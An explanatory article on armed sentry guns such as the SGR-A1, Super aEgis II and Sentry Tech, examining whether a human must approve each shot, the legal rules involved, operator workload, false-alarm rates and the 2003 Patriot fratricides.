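# Human approval to fire in armed sentry systems

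## What is an armed sentry system, and where does the human come in?

An armed sentry system is a gun on a fixed mount whose sensors find and track targets around a border, a military base or another guarded site. An operator can fire it from a remote control room. These guns resemble the rapid-fire cannon that protect warships from missiles, but they fire smaller rounds and are usually used against people, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Most users set the gun so that it cannot fire at a target until a human gives permission, known as engagement authorisation, but some manufacturers have built guns that can fire without it.

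States wanted sentry guns because borders are long, guards get tired and soldiers are scarce. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, but acknowledged that militaries value the forerunners of these weapons because they save manpower, protect the military's own troops and speed up the response. These motives persist. In October 2026, after a land mine injured three soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, South Korea's army chief proposed using robots and drones, though not sentry guns, for dangerous missions there (Bahk, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, 2026).

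The prospect of a gun with no human in control caused alarm. Human Rights Watch argued that a robot could not read the intentions that distinguish a frightened civilian from a dangerous fighter, that it would lack the compassion that sometimes holds a soldier back, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends these concerns to policing, where the organisation also expects such weapons to appear.

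### The parts of the gun

A sentry gun typically carries a colour camera for daylight and a thermal camera, which detects heat and so shows a warm body against cold ground in complete darkness. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the target by timing a pulse of light there and back. Tracking software searches the pictures for heat and movement that match a stored pattern, then steers the motorised mount so the barrel follows whatever it has found. An operator can use a loudspeaker and microphone to talk to the person in view. A cable or radio link carries pictures and sound to the control room and commands back to the gun.

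The Super aEgis II, a South Korean model, has a 12.7 mm weapon as standard, on a mount that turns through a full circle at 60 degrees a second, according to the maker's figures, which Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce. The maker claims its sensors can pick out a human-sized target at 3 km in daylight and 2.2 km at night. Someone walking at 5 km an hour would take 36 minutes to cover the daytime distance, which leaves an operator time to look, ask and think, but a truck at 60 km an hour would take only three minutes. Fog, undergrowth or a dip in the ground can make the warning much shorter, and automatic target recognition deteriorates rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings.

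### From detection to ceasing fire

When someone walks towards the fence of an air base guarded by a sentry gun, people have already made several choices that affect what happens next, but none about that particular person. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that humans partly select a target before they switch a weapon on, by choosing the criteria, building the profile that the sensors will match and setting how confident a match must be. With a sentry gun, they also decide where it stands and which ground it covers.

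The first step is detection, which the machine normally does. The thermal camera picks up a warm, moving patch, and the software raises an alarm in the control room. An operator watching the screen could spot the same patch, but much of the reason for buying the system is to spare someone hours of watching. The machine also tracks the target, using a rangefinder to measure its distance and motors to keep the barrel pointed at it, although an operator can take over.

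The next step is classification, or working out what the moving thing is, which the machine can do only up to a point. The guns that Boulanin and Verbruggen studied recognised targets chiefly by heat and motion, so they could not tell a civilian from a soldier. One manufacturer was reportedly working on software to sort friend from foe by uniform. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, and a current system may well be better at recognising clothing and weapons. A human looking at a good picture can also use knowledge from outside it, such as that a farmer crosses that field every night to check a pump.

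The next step is the challenge, which may be a spoken warning, a request for a password or a demand to surrender. On some guns the operator delivers it through a loudspeaker, while the Super aEgis II has a speech interface that can question and warn a person by itself. A system is working in an automatic mode when it carries out a step without a human command. That step could be sounding an alarm or opening fire, so a gun can issue challenges automatically and still need a human for every shot.

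The walker may stop, run or keep coming. The decision whether to shoot can again be left to a human operator or to the software. An operator judges the walker's reaction and may well decide not to fire. One South Korean model reportedly needs two people for each gun, an operator and a commander. The software applies a rule that somebody wrote earlier, such as firing at anyone who passes a certain line after two warnings. That rule may be sensible for the place, but its author wrote it without seeing the walker.

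In an armed sentry system, software keeps the gun aimed and a signal fires it. The important distinction is whether a person or a program sends that signal. In the most restrictive mode of the Super aEgis II, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate manual command to shoot.

The software can stop firing after a set number of rounds or when it loses the target, and an operator who is still watching can stop it sooner. Before the firing stops, the person being fired on may already be wounded or have both hands up. Attackers must spare anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, as Brehm explains in *Targeting people* (2019). An operator who approved fire ten seconds earlier could not have known what would happen next, so a person or software has to keep checking the target after the first round.

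### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons describe the human's role with terms based on a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. The simplest way to tell these terms apart is to ask what the gun does by default, when the human does nothing.

Armed sentry systems can be classified by what happens when the operator does nothing. With a human *in* the loop, the gun doesn't fire. If the operator is asleep or away from the desk, it only keeps tracking. With a human *on* the loop, the gun fires unless the human stops it, so silence counts as consent. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires with nobody supervising at the time. Human Rights Watch defined the terms in much the same way in 2012, by whether the weapon needs a human command, works under a human who can override it, or needs no human input.

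The usual argument for accepting silence as consent comes from missile defence. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* summarises a scheme by the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who use "on the loop" for defensive weapons such as anti-missile batteries, which must fire faster than a human can react in order to work. Boulanin and Verbruggen likewise found that militaries intended most existing weapons of this kind to fire by themselves only when humans had no time to respond. This reasoning applies poorly to a person on foot half an hour from the fence, but better to a vehicle approaching at speed or a person who is already close and armed.

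The distinction between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons is also not sharp. An operator who watches one gun and has two minutes to cancel a shot is supervising it, but an operator with a dozen screens and two seconds has little chance to intervene. For this reason Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is very limited. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, makes a similar point with a sentry gun that engages anything moving within a given area once a commander turns it on. A human still chose the gun, the place and the moment, and Reitinger concludes that on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons differ in degree rather than kind.

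### Capability, setting and orders

One gun can offer all three arrangements. The Super aEgis II has them as modes, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) quotes Brian Cox describing a system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on the operator's preference. Calling a gun "autonomous" or "human-controlled" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which of the three arrangements they mean.

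The human's role in an armed sentry system depends on the gun's capability, its setting and its orders. Capability is what the equipment can do. A gun can fire by itself if its software can pick a target and its firing circuit will accept a signal from the software. The setting is what someone has configured the software to do at present. Orders are what commanders and governments permit the people who run the gun to do with it. A gun may be capable of firing alone but be set to wait for approval, and its operator may be under orders to call a superior before approving anything.

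A journalist who calls a gun fully autonomous and a ministry that denies it can both be right, because the journalist may be describing the gun's capability and the ministry its setting or the operators' orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives a similar example involving drones. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The article adds that only doctrine and policy keep some other weapons from operating fully autonomously.

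The distinction matters for safety because orders control only what people do. If the orders forbid unapproved fire but someone has left the gun in its automatic firing mode, the gun will still fire without approval. A gun can also strictly require approval while its operator is under orders to approve everything. An operator with the right password can change a setting in moments, but if the gun was built with no connection between its targeting software and its trigger, an engineer would have to add one.

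In diplomacy, an autonomous weapon system usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the definition is applied to the mode in use, a sentry gun with several modes counts as an autonomous weapon in one mode but not in another. Just Security roughly equates American policy's term "semi-autonomous" with having a human in the loop, and "operator-supervised" with having a human on the loop.

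### The rules a shot must meet

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to a sentry gun in an armed conflict as it does to a rifle. Three of its rules matter most here. Under distinction, an attacker may aim at fighters and military objects but not at civilians or anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, and to choose means that limit harm to civilians.

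The principle of distinction matters most when a target is being classified. If a gun recognises people by heat and motion alone, someone else has to establish that the person detected is a fighter, or the army has to be sure that only fighters could be there. Sari argues in *Target Selection by Machines* that the duty to check applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object on the screen is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Likewise, knowing that enemy soldiers sometimes cross at night does not show that a person crossing tonight is one of them. Proportionality also requires considering what lies beyond the target, since a heavy machine-gun round that misses may travel on into a village.

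Many participants in the debate also ask for meaningful human control. This standard requires humans to have real and informed control over the use of force, but it has no agreed definition.

Much sentry duty, though, takes place in peacetime. A gun guarding a quiet border or a power station then comes under law-enforcement rules, the human rights standards that allow lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. Under those rules, walking up to the fence and ignoring two warnings does not by itself justify shooting someone, even a correctly identified enemy soldier.

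## Which sentry guns can fire by themselves, and how have they been used?

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could find only three models of armed sentry system: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and the Sentry Tech from Israel. The Super aEgis II can fire by itself, since its maker sells it with a mode for doing so. The Sentry Tech needs human approval to fire. Writers have argued since 2007 about whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself, partly because few of them separate what the gun could do from how its owners had set it.

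### The SGR-A1

South Korea's commerce ministry unveiled the SGR-A1 (which many later accounts call the SGR-1) in September 2006. Companies led by Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence business, had developed it for the border with North Korea. The government expected to have fewer soldiers in future and wanted robots to stand guard in their place. According to UPI (2006), the military planned to test several and then deploy hundreds along the border and at other installations from late 2007.

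Kumagai's *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007) described a low-light camera and pattern-recognition software that distinguished humans from animals and other objects. The ministry's figures for range depended on the task. UPI reported a daytime range of 2.4 miles (about 4 km) for observing, and Redmondmag's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006) reported 2 km for telling a person from a vehicle. Both ranges were halved at night. The robot could also check a password, but only within 10 metres, so it could use this to identify a soldier returning to the post but not a distant stranger.

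The gun had a shorter range than the cameras. Velez-Green (2015), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, put the range of a light machine gun at 800 metres. On these figures, the software could recognise a person walking towards the gun at 5 km an hour more than 14 minutes before they came within its range in daylight, but less than two and a half minutes before at night. An operator needn't fire as soon as someone comes within range, but has much less time to decide at night than the advertised ranges suggest.

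The ministry offered the robot with a machine gun or rubber bullets. According to sales literature quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, its mount could hold different machine guns. The robot also came with an acoustic device whose tone could make intruders nauseous enough to drop to the ground. It cost around £200,000.

Army Technology described the steps leading to a shot in its report on a trial in June 2010. Heat and motion detectors picked up a possible threat and alerted a command centre, where an operator tried to identify it through the robot's audio and video link. If that failed, the operator could order the robot to fire its machine gun or 40 mm grenade launcher. Taken literally, this means the operator could have someone shot because they could not be identified, whereas the principle of distinction requires the attacker to establish first that the target is lawful.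 The short news item probably condensed a longer set of orders, but the sequence it describes is still worrying.

The SGR-A1 reportedly needed both an operator and a commander. Boulanin and Verbruggen don't explain how the two divided the decision to fire, though their titles suggest that one handled the gun and the other gave permission. Using two people per gun saves little manpower, since two soldiers could stand at the post themselves. With that staffing, the robot's main benefits would be to move them out of danger and to keep watching when they got tired. Velez-Green imagined operators in Seoul or elsewhere each monitoring several robots, which would require fewer soldiers but leave each of them less time for any one decision.

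The first plan to deploy the robots seems to have failed because they missed people. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea ended a year-long test in autumn 2007 and then halted its plans to replace human guards along parts of the border, because the sensors were not sensitive or reliable enough to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. StrategyPage, a military news site, gives no source for this, but it fits later events. The hundreds of robots due in late 2007 did not appear, and the army was running trials again in 2010. An operator who must approve each shot can refuse to fire at a farmer the software has flagged, but can't correct for missed infiltrators because the software doesn't alert the operator to people it fails to detect.

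### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

The most quoted evidence that the SGR-A1 can fire by itself is a sentence in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report from California Polytechnic State University for the US Navy's research office. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) wrote, without citing a source, that a soldier could fire the gun manually or the robot could fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". In the same chapter, they concluded that no military robot then in the field had full autonomy in a wide context, and that many relied on human supervision to fire. Both statements can be true if the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode that nobody used. But the first statement, quoted alone, suggests that the gun guards the border without human supervision.

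In a 2007 interview, Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that the ultimate decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot was able to make the decision. The quote is weak evidence for that, because an engineer whose gun had no automatic mode could have said the same thing.

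Velez-Green also lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross* and several large news organisations as having reported an autonomous function. Their reports add little evidence if they drew on the same interview or the same sentence in the California source.

A patent is better evidence, at least of what Samsung's engineers had in mind. Samsung Electronics' *Automatic shooting mechanism and robot having the same*, based on a Korean filing of March 2006, covers a sentry robot that can release its gun's safety and fire without a human operator. The mechanism has two solenoids, electromagnets that move a rod when current flows through them. One pushes the gun's safety pin into the firing position, and springs push the pin back to safe when the current stops. The other moves a link against a pivoting lever, which presses the trigger. Either a user or "a predetermined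 control mechanism" can supply the current for the shot, and the robot can shoot at an enemy according to a set algorithm.

The patent doesn't mention the SGR-A1, and companies patent many things they never build. But it does show how small the mechanical difference is between a gun that needs approval to fire and one that doesn't. The same two electromagnets respond to current sent by a remote operator or by a program, so whether the gun needs approval depends on whether the program can send that current.

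Samsung Techwin has consistently denied that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. Velez-Green quotes the company telling *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, saying in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2013 the company was still placing the decision with a human in a remote bunker, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, although unnamed experts suggested that an operator could hack the robot to let it decide for itself. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote in a photo caption that the robot could fire "if a human grants the command". In the sales literature that IFSEC Global quotes, Samsung called the system "remote controlled" and offered automatic tracking but not automatic fire.

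Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode even if the gun had one, because they had already had so much bad press about killer robots. This is a fair reason to give their denials less weight, but it isn't evidence that the gun had one, and Velez-Green accepts that the conflicting reports leave the matter uncertain.

Most likely, Samsung designed hardware that could have accepted a firing signal from software, but the guns the army tried waited for a human. Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing after most of this argument had taken place, also described an SGR-A1 that could only alert an operator, who then took control. If the key physically broke the firing circuit, no program could fire the gun until somebody turned it. If it only signaled to the software that an operator was present, a software change could have bypassed the key.

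Velez-Green argues that a gun that fires unless somebody stops it would deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed. If operators had to approve each target, waves of attackers or simultaneous crossings at several points could overwhelm them, and a sniper could escape in the time it took to get permission. Velez-Green also points out that there are no civilians in the demilitarised zone and that most refugees leave North Korea through China, and says Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. Lin and colleagues also say the robot did not need to tell friend from foe there, because the army presumed that anyone who entered was hostile.

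The presumption that every human is an enemy fits an invasion much better than an ordinary night. StrategyPage (2020) reports that people occasionally get across, that most incidents involve North Koreans trying to escape and claim asylum, and that a warning usually persuades them to identify themselves or turn back. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026) adds the rarer case of a South Korean criminal who tried to escape arrest by crossing. A robot programmed with that presumption would misidentify most of the people who walked towards it. Velez-Green concedes that an operator who switched off such a gun after a mistake would probably be too late to save its first victims.

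### The Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, another South Korean company, unveiled the Super aEgis II in December 2010. It is a heavier weapon than the SGR-A1. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists a 12.7 mm machine gun as standard, with a 40 mm grenade launcher and portable surface-to-air missiles as options. The entry also lists a control link that normally runs over a cable but can be wireless. The gun can reportedly detect explosives under a person's outer clothing. If that works, it would give an operator information that even a nearby guard wouldn't have.

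DoDAAM has been open about the automatic mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing Simon Parkin's 2015 reporting for BBC Future, write that the company originally meant the gun to carry out every step by itself, from detecting a person through questioning and warning them to opening fire. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DoDAAM revised the system to offer its present three modes. The company said that all its customers had chosen to keep a human in the loop, with the password and the manual command.

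The password guards against unauthorized or accidental firing. It does not help the operator identify the figure on the screen, so it does little to prevent the mistakes the buyers feared, except by making the operator pause. Its effect also depends on how often the operator has to enter it. If the gun locks again after each target, the operator must both enter the password and give the manual command each time. If the operator can unlock the gun for a whole shift, firing at a detected target takes only the manual command.

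It is encouraging that the customers themselves, armed forces and security services interested in buying a sentry gun, asked for a human to stay in charge of the trigger. DoDAAM added a mode to meet this request but kept the automatic ones. Army Guide's specification lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" as a feature, along with simple switching to manual operation in an emergency. The statement about how customers had set their guns comes from the company and dates from 2015, so any of them could have changed the setting since.

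DoDAAM has reportedly exported the gun to its known users, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use it to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. Boulanin and Verbruggen record no case of one firing at a person. According to StrategyPage, DoDAAM and the military tested it extensively in autonomous mode in South Korea, especially to see whether it could detect people at the sensors' full daytime range. The tests show that the army was interested in what the gun could do by itself, but automatically detecting people falls far short of shooting them without human control.

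DoDAAM also sells a version of the Super aEgis II on an unmanned vehicle, the Athena. There is good reason to doubt the allegation that the South Korean army has used the Athena in combat in Iraq. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that very little public information exists, and one of the two articles they cite dates from 2005, five years before DoDAAM completed the Super aEgis II.

### Did South Korea put guns in the demilitarised zone?

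Boulanin and Verbruggen state that neither Korean gun has ever been fielded in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, because the armistice that ended the fighting in 1953 prohibits weapons there. They add that the South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017.

Several other accounts describe sentry guns on the border. Army Technology, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reported in 2010 that the army had placed a set of Samsung's robots at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone for trials, and that the robots would go to guard posts along the whole border if the trials went well. Velez-Green says that the SGR-A1 was reportedly first tested in the zone in 2010 and that several units were reportedly operational by 2015. StrategyPage wrote in 2011, and again in June 2026, that South Korea had been installing unmanned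 towers with sensors and machine guns along the zone. Samsung Techwin's American branch has also advertised that its sentry robots had served along the border.

Some of this conflict is about wording. A gun "along" the zone could stand just south of it, outside the armistice's ban on weapons in the zone, and still fire into it. A guard post "on the southern side" of the zone could be in its southern half or just beyond its edge. A trial also differs from a deployment, so the army could have tested a few guns at one post, removed them and truthfully said that it had never fielded any.

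StrategyPage's account also has problems. It identifies the towers as Super aEgis II guns, but DoDAAM unveiled that model only in December 2010, six months after the trial that Army Technology attributes to Samsung's robot. Army Technology's report on the Super aEgis II said that nobody had confirmed its deployment on the border. StrategyPage may have attached the new gun's name to the older gun's trial. The 2026 article repeats the 2011 wording almost exactly, so it adds little confirmation. In 2013 TribLive still reported that Samsung planned to deploy its robots, which would be odd if a line of them had already been in place along the border for three years.

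Boulanin and Verbruggen's flat denial that the SGR-A1 was deployed in the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) is also open to doubt. They infer it from a legal ban, but heavily armed soldiers have faced each other across the zone for decades, and in May 2020 North Korean troops fired a heavy machine gun from their edge of it. One of the two articles they cite for the SGR-A1's use abroad, from the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in July 2010, has the headline "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

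The army probably tried SGR-A1s at a guard post in the zone or on its edge in 2010, but there is no good evidence that it later installed a lasting line of them. The army chief's October 2026 proposal to bring in robots for dangerous missions in the zone suggests that soldiers still do most of this work. The accounts that state most firmly that the guns were there also say that humans controlled their firing. Army Technology describes an operator who orders the robot to shoot, and StrategyPage wrote in 2011 that human operators controlled whether the turrets could fire.

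### The Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence

Israel's gun has a much longer record of use. Rafael, an Israeli arms company, completed the Sentry Tech in 2007, and the Israeli army installed it along the border with the Gaza Strip. Soldiers there call it by a Hebrew name meaning "sees, fires". Small concrete towers stand a few hundred metres apart, each with a 12.7 mm machine gun under a protective cover and a fibre-optic link to a control room. The guns can reach almost 1,500 metres, so neighbouring towers cover much of the same ground.

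A single soldier operates the weapon. Cameras, ground sensors, radar, drones and crewed aircraft all send information to the control room, so something other than the gun often detects a person first. The system can find a target and keep the gun aimed at it without help, but it does not fire without human input. Once it has a target, it alerts the operator, who takes control. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the operator uses the gun's video and audio equipment to make contact and issue a warning, watches how the person reacts and decides whether to fire.

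Israeli sources have reportedly described the process for authorising a killing as complex, but have also said that it can take less than two minutes. In two minutes, someone walking at 5 km an hour covers about 170 metres, and someone running at 15 km an hour covers 500 metres, a third of the gun's range. There is therefore usually time for approval if the operator notices the person early, but a runner who first appears close to the fence may reach it before anyone has given permission.

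The same sources say that the guns mostly fire warning shots, if they fire at all. The cover has to open before the gun can shoot, and people nearby often retreat when they see it move. The moving cover therefore serves as an unintended warning that people can understand without sharing a language.

Even so, the guns have reportedly shot dozens of people. The first reported killing came in December 2008, during Israel's offensive in Gaza. None of the other sentry guns has a comparable record. A soldier approved each shot, so requiring human approval hasn't limited the guns to deterrence. The towers were also vulnerable to attack, and Hamas disabled guns along the fence in October 2023.

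The army may at first have expected to need the soldier only temporarily. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch quoted an Israeli commander as saying that a human would have to stay in the loop at least in the early phases of deployment, and took this to mean that humans might not always be part of the process. Ten years after the first guns were installed, Boulanin and Verbruggen still described a weapon that could only raise an alert and wait for a human, so the army had apparently kept the soldier's role.

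A newer Israeli weapon leaves more of the choice to the user. Unmanned Systems Technology's *AI-Powered Remote Control Weapons Station Unveiled* (2022) describes the Pitbull, a gun mount from the company General Robotics that an operator aims and fires from a tablet. Customers can switch off one optional function because, in the company's words, "some users want to maintain full control of the weapon at all times". This implies that users have less than full control when the function is on. The Israeli army has used the Pitbull on the Jaguar, an unmanned vehicle that patrols the border. The vehicle-mounted gun does the same job as an armed sentry system, though it is not strictly one, and it can move to wherever sensors have detected someone.

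### Guns that shoot at drones

The Pitbull can also be used against drones, which account for much of the recent interest in automatic guns. An operator has minutes to decide whether to fire at a person on foot, but a drone flying at 150 km an hour covers the Sentry Tech's whole range in 36 seconds, and several may arrive together.

Armies accepted automatic fire against fast-moving objects long ago. Lin and colleagues describe the Phalanx, a 20 mm gun that protects American warships from missiles. Its radar and computer search for a target, assess the threat, fire and check whether the target has been destroyed. The US Army adopted a land version to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Because this version guards a site from the ground and fires by itself, it was in a broad sense an automatic sentry gun, and it came before any of the three models that Boulanin and Verbruggen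 counted. Its danger to civilians was different from theirs. Lin and colleagues report concern that debris could fall on people living near the base, but nobody expected the gun to mistake a person for a rocket.

In May 2025 Ukraine unveiled the Sky Sentinel, a cheaper turret based on the same idea. It uses radar and AI software to aim a heavy machine gun, and by then it had shot down a Shahed attack drone without human input. Each turret costs about $150,000, and a small town needs 10 to 30 of them. The gun is an M2 Browning, the same type used on the Gaza fence, where a soldier must give the command to fire.

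The American equivalent is the Bullfrog, made by Allen Control Systems. It puts an M240, an ordinary infantry machine gun, on a rotating mount with a camera and software that recognises and tracks targets. The Pentagon tested it in 2024 after a series of drone attacks on American troops abroad, and the Marine Corps has since chosen it. The company has reportedly said the turret is capable of full autonomy and left the government to decide whether to use that ability.

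A gun's intended purpose only weakly limits what it can shoot. An M240 that can hit a small drone can also hit a person, and the mount turns towards whatever the software selects. If a commander wants the Bullfrog to fire automatically at drones but never at people, either the software has to tell them apart every time, or the mount has to stop the barrel from dropping low enough to hit anyone on the ground. A mechanical stop would be more dependable, but it would also prevent the gun from shooting at low-flying drones.

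### Approval as a setting

Customers choose in the settings whether the Super aEgis II needs human approval to fire, and the same is probably true of the Bullfrog. The Pitbull's users can also decide how much control to keep. The Sentry Tech comes closest to requiring human approval by design, though its software does everything up to the shot.

So far customers have mostly chosen to keep a human in charge of firing when the target might be a person. Their reasons were practical as well as moral, since a gun that shoots one of the owner's own soldiers or an asylum seeker causes serious trouble for whoever switched it on. But a customer can switch to firing without approval without buying a new weapon or asking the manufacturer for permission. An inspector at an air base in the Gulf would see the same cameras, cable and machine gun in either mode, and would have to examine the gun's software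 and trigger wiring to find out whether it could fire without approval.

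## Does the person who approves a shot really decide?

Customers who insist on human approval are relying on the operator to refuse bad shots. An operator makes a real decision when they study the figure on the screen, form a view and feel free to refuse. If they press the button because the software has labelled the figure "hostile", their approval adds little except a short delay and someone to blame. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled military decisions. The critics were worried about speed, which is less of a problem for sentry guns because they mostly face people on foot.

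### How long the operator has

The Super aEgis II has a claimed range of 2.2 km at night. From that distance, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would take about 26 minutes to reach the gun, and someone running at 4 metres a second about nine minutes. The operator has less time than that, because an armed intruder becomes dangerous before reaching the gun. If the guards want to decide before the intruder is within 300 metres, they have almost 23 minutes for a walker and almost eight for a runner. That is long enough to zoom in, ask a question over the loudspeaker, wait for an answer and telephone a superior.

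The operator has much less time if the person is first seen close to the gun. Someone who climbs out of a ditch 200 metres away can walk to the gun in under two and a half minutes, or run there in 50 seconds. A sniper doesn't need to approach and may fire seconds after the operator first notices them, so the operator has to judge at a glance whether a long thin object someone is carrying is a rifle.

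The operator can also run out of time when a crowd approaches. Suppose 20 people start running from 2.2 km away and the operator spends a minute on each. The operator will have assessed nine of them by the time all 20 arrive. The operator could approve fire on the whole group in time, but that would mean approving the shooting of 11 people without assessing them.

### One operator, several guns

An army needs fewer soldiers if each operator handles several guns, but each added gun takes up more of the operator's time. Suppose each gun raises three alarms an hour and the operator spends an average of two minutes on each alarm. One gun then takes up six minutes of every hour, and ten guns take up the whole hour.

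Delays start well before ten guns because alarms arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random and the checks vary widely in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator looks at a new alarm. It is the average checking time multiplied by b/(1 − b), where b is the fraction of the time the operator is busy.

| Guns per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait before the operator looks |
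|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit |

With nine guns, the average wait is 18 minutes, twice as long as a runner needs to cover 2.2 km. If the operator spends one minute on each alarm instead of two, the average wait falls to about 49 seconds. An overloaded operator therefore has a strong reason to look less carefully, even if nobody tells them to. In practice, alarms also come in clusters, such as when a herd of deer crosses the line or several people attack at once, so waits can be longest during an attack, when delay is most dangerous.

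On most nights, though, nothing happens, and the operator may be tired when an alert comes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a study of tired and alert people looking for underwater threats. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve the performance of alert participants. Fatigue did not make participants with the software worse at detection, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. If this holds for sentry duty, a commander should give less weight to a tired operator's confidence.

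### When most alarms are false

Most of a very accurate classifier's "hostile" labels can be wrong if few of the people it classifies are attackers. In another invented example, a gun's sensors detect 10,000 people, of whom 10 are attackers. The software labels 99% of the attackers "hostile" and gives the same label to 1% of everyone else. It therefore produces about 10 true "hostile" labels and 100 false ones, so only about 9% are right. The maker could still truthfully advertise the software as 99% accurate, because it classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly.

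If the operator approves 95% of the "hostile" labels and refuses the rest more or less at random, they will approve fire on nine attackers and 95 other people. A much more careful operator, who spotted 90% of the false labels and still approved 95% of the true ones, would approve fire on nine attackers and 10 other people, which is far better but still terrible. To get wrongful approvals down to one, the operator would have to spot 99% of the false labels.

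Catching the software's mistakes is especially hard if the operator has only the same images the software uses. If a man carrying a fence post looks like a man carrying a rifle in the thermal picture, the operator may make the same mistake as the software. The operator needs a different view or some outside knowledge, such as the fact that a work crew is mending the fence that night.

The same gun's labels would be right much more often in an invasion. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were attackers, the software would produce 4,950 true labels and 50 false ones, so 99% of the labels would be right. An army that tests its gun against mock assaults may therefore greatly overestimate how well the gun will perform on a quiet border.

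An operator who sees ten false alarms for every real one will probably learn to distrust the software, and may then dismiss a real attacker. Software that wrongly labelled only one in 10,000 harmless people as attackers would produce about one false alarm for every ten real ones, but the operator would have to notice that one mistake after a run of correct alarms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors by over-relying on software when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Less of the safety would then come from the operator, but the better software would still be far safer overall, since even an operator who approved everything would wrongly approve about one shooting for every ten real attackers, instead of 100.

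### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army learned in combat how little a human supervisor can contribute. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot (human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which a person only supervises and can intervene (human on the loop). In two of its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

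The software wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further launch, so they left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This in effect added a human approval step, because nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

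That step failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile where the software had predicted one, and the missile from the launcher hit the F-18 instead.

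The director had approved a shot without knowing it. Someone could make the same mistake with a sentry gun that has several modes if they unlock it as a precaution without realising that a colleague has left it set to fire by itself. An approval step should therefore do only one thing, and the screen should show plainly what will happen next.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the Army had trained the crews to act as they did and encouraged them to trust the system. He had warned about such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992, so this account partly vindicates him. But the Army's chief of air defence artillery, Michael Vane, had similar concerns. Vane complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, and told Hawley's organisation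 that the crews' work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

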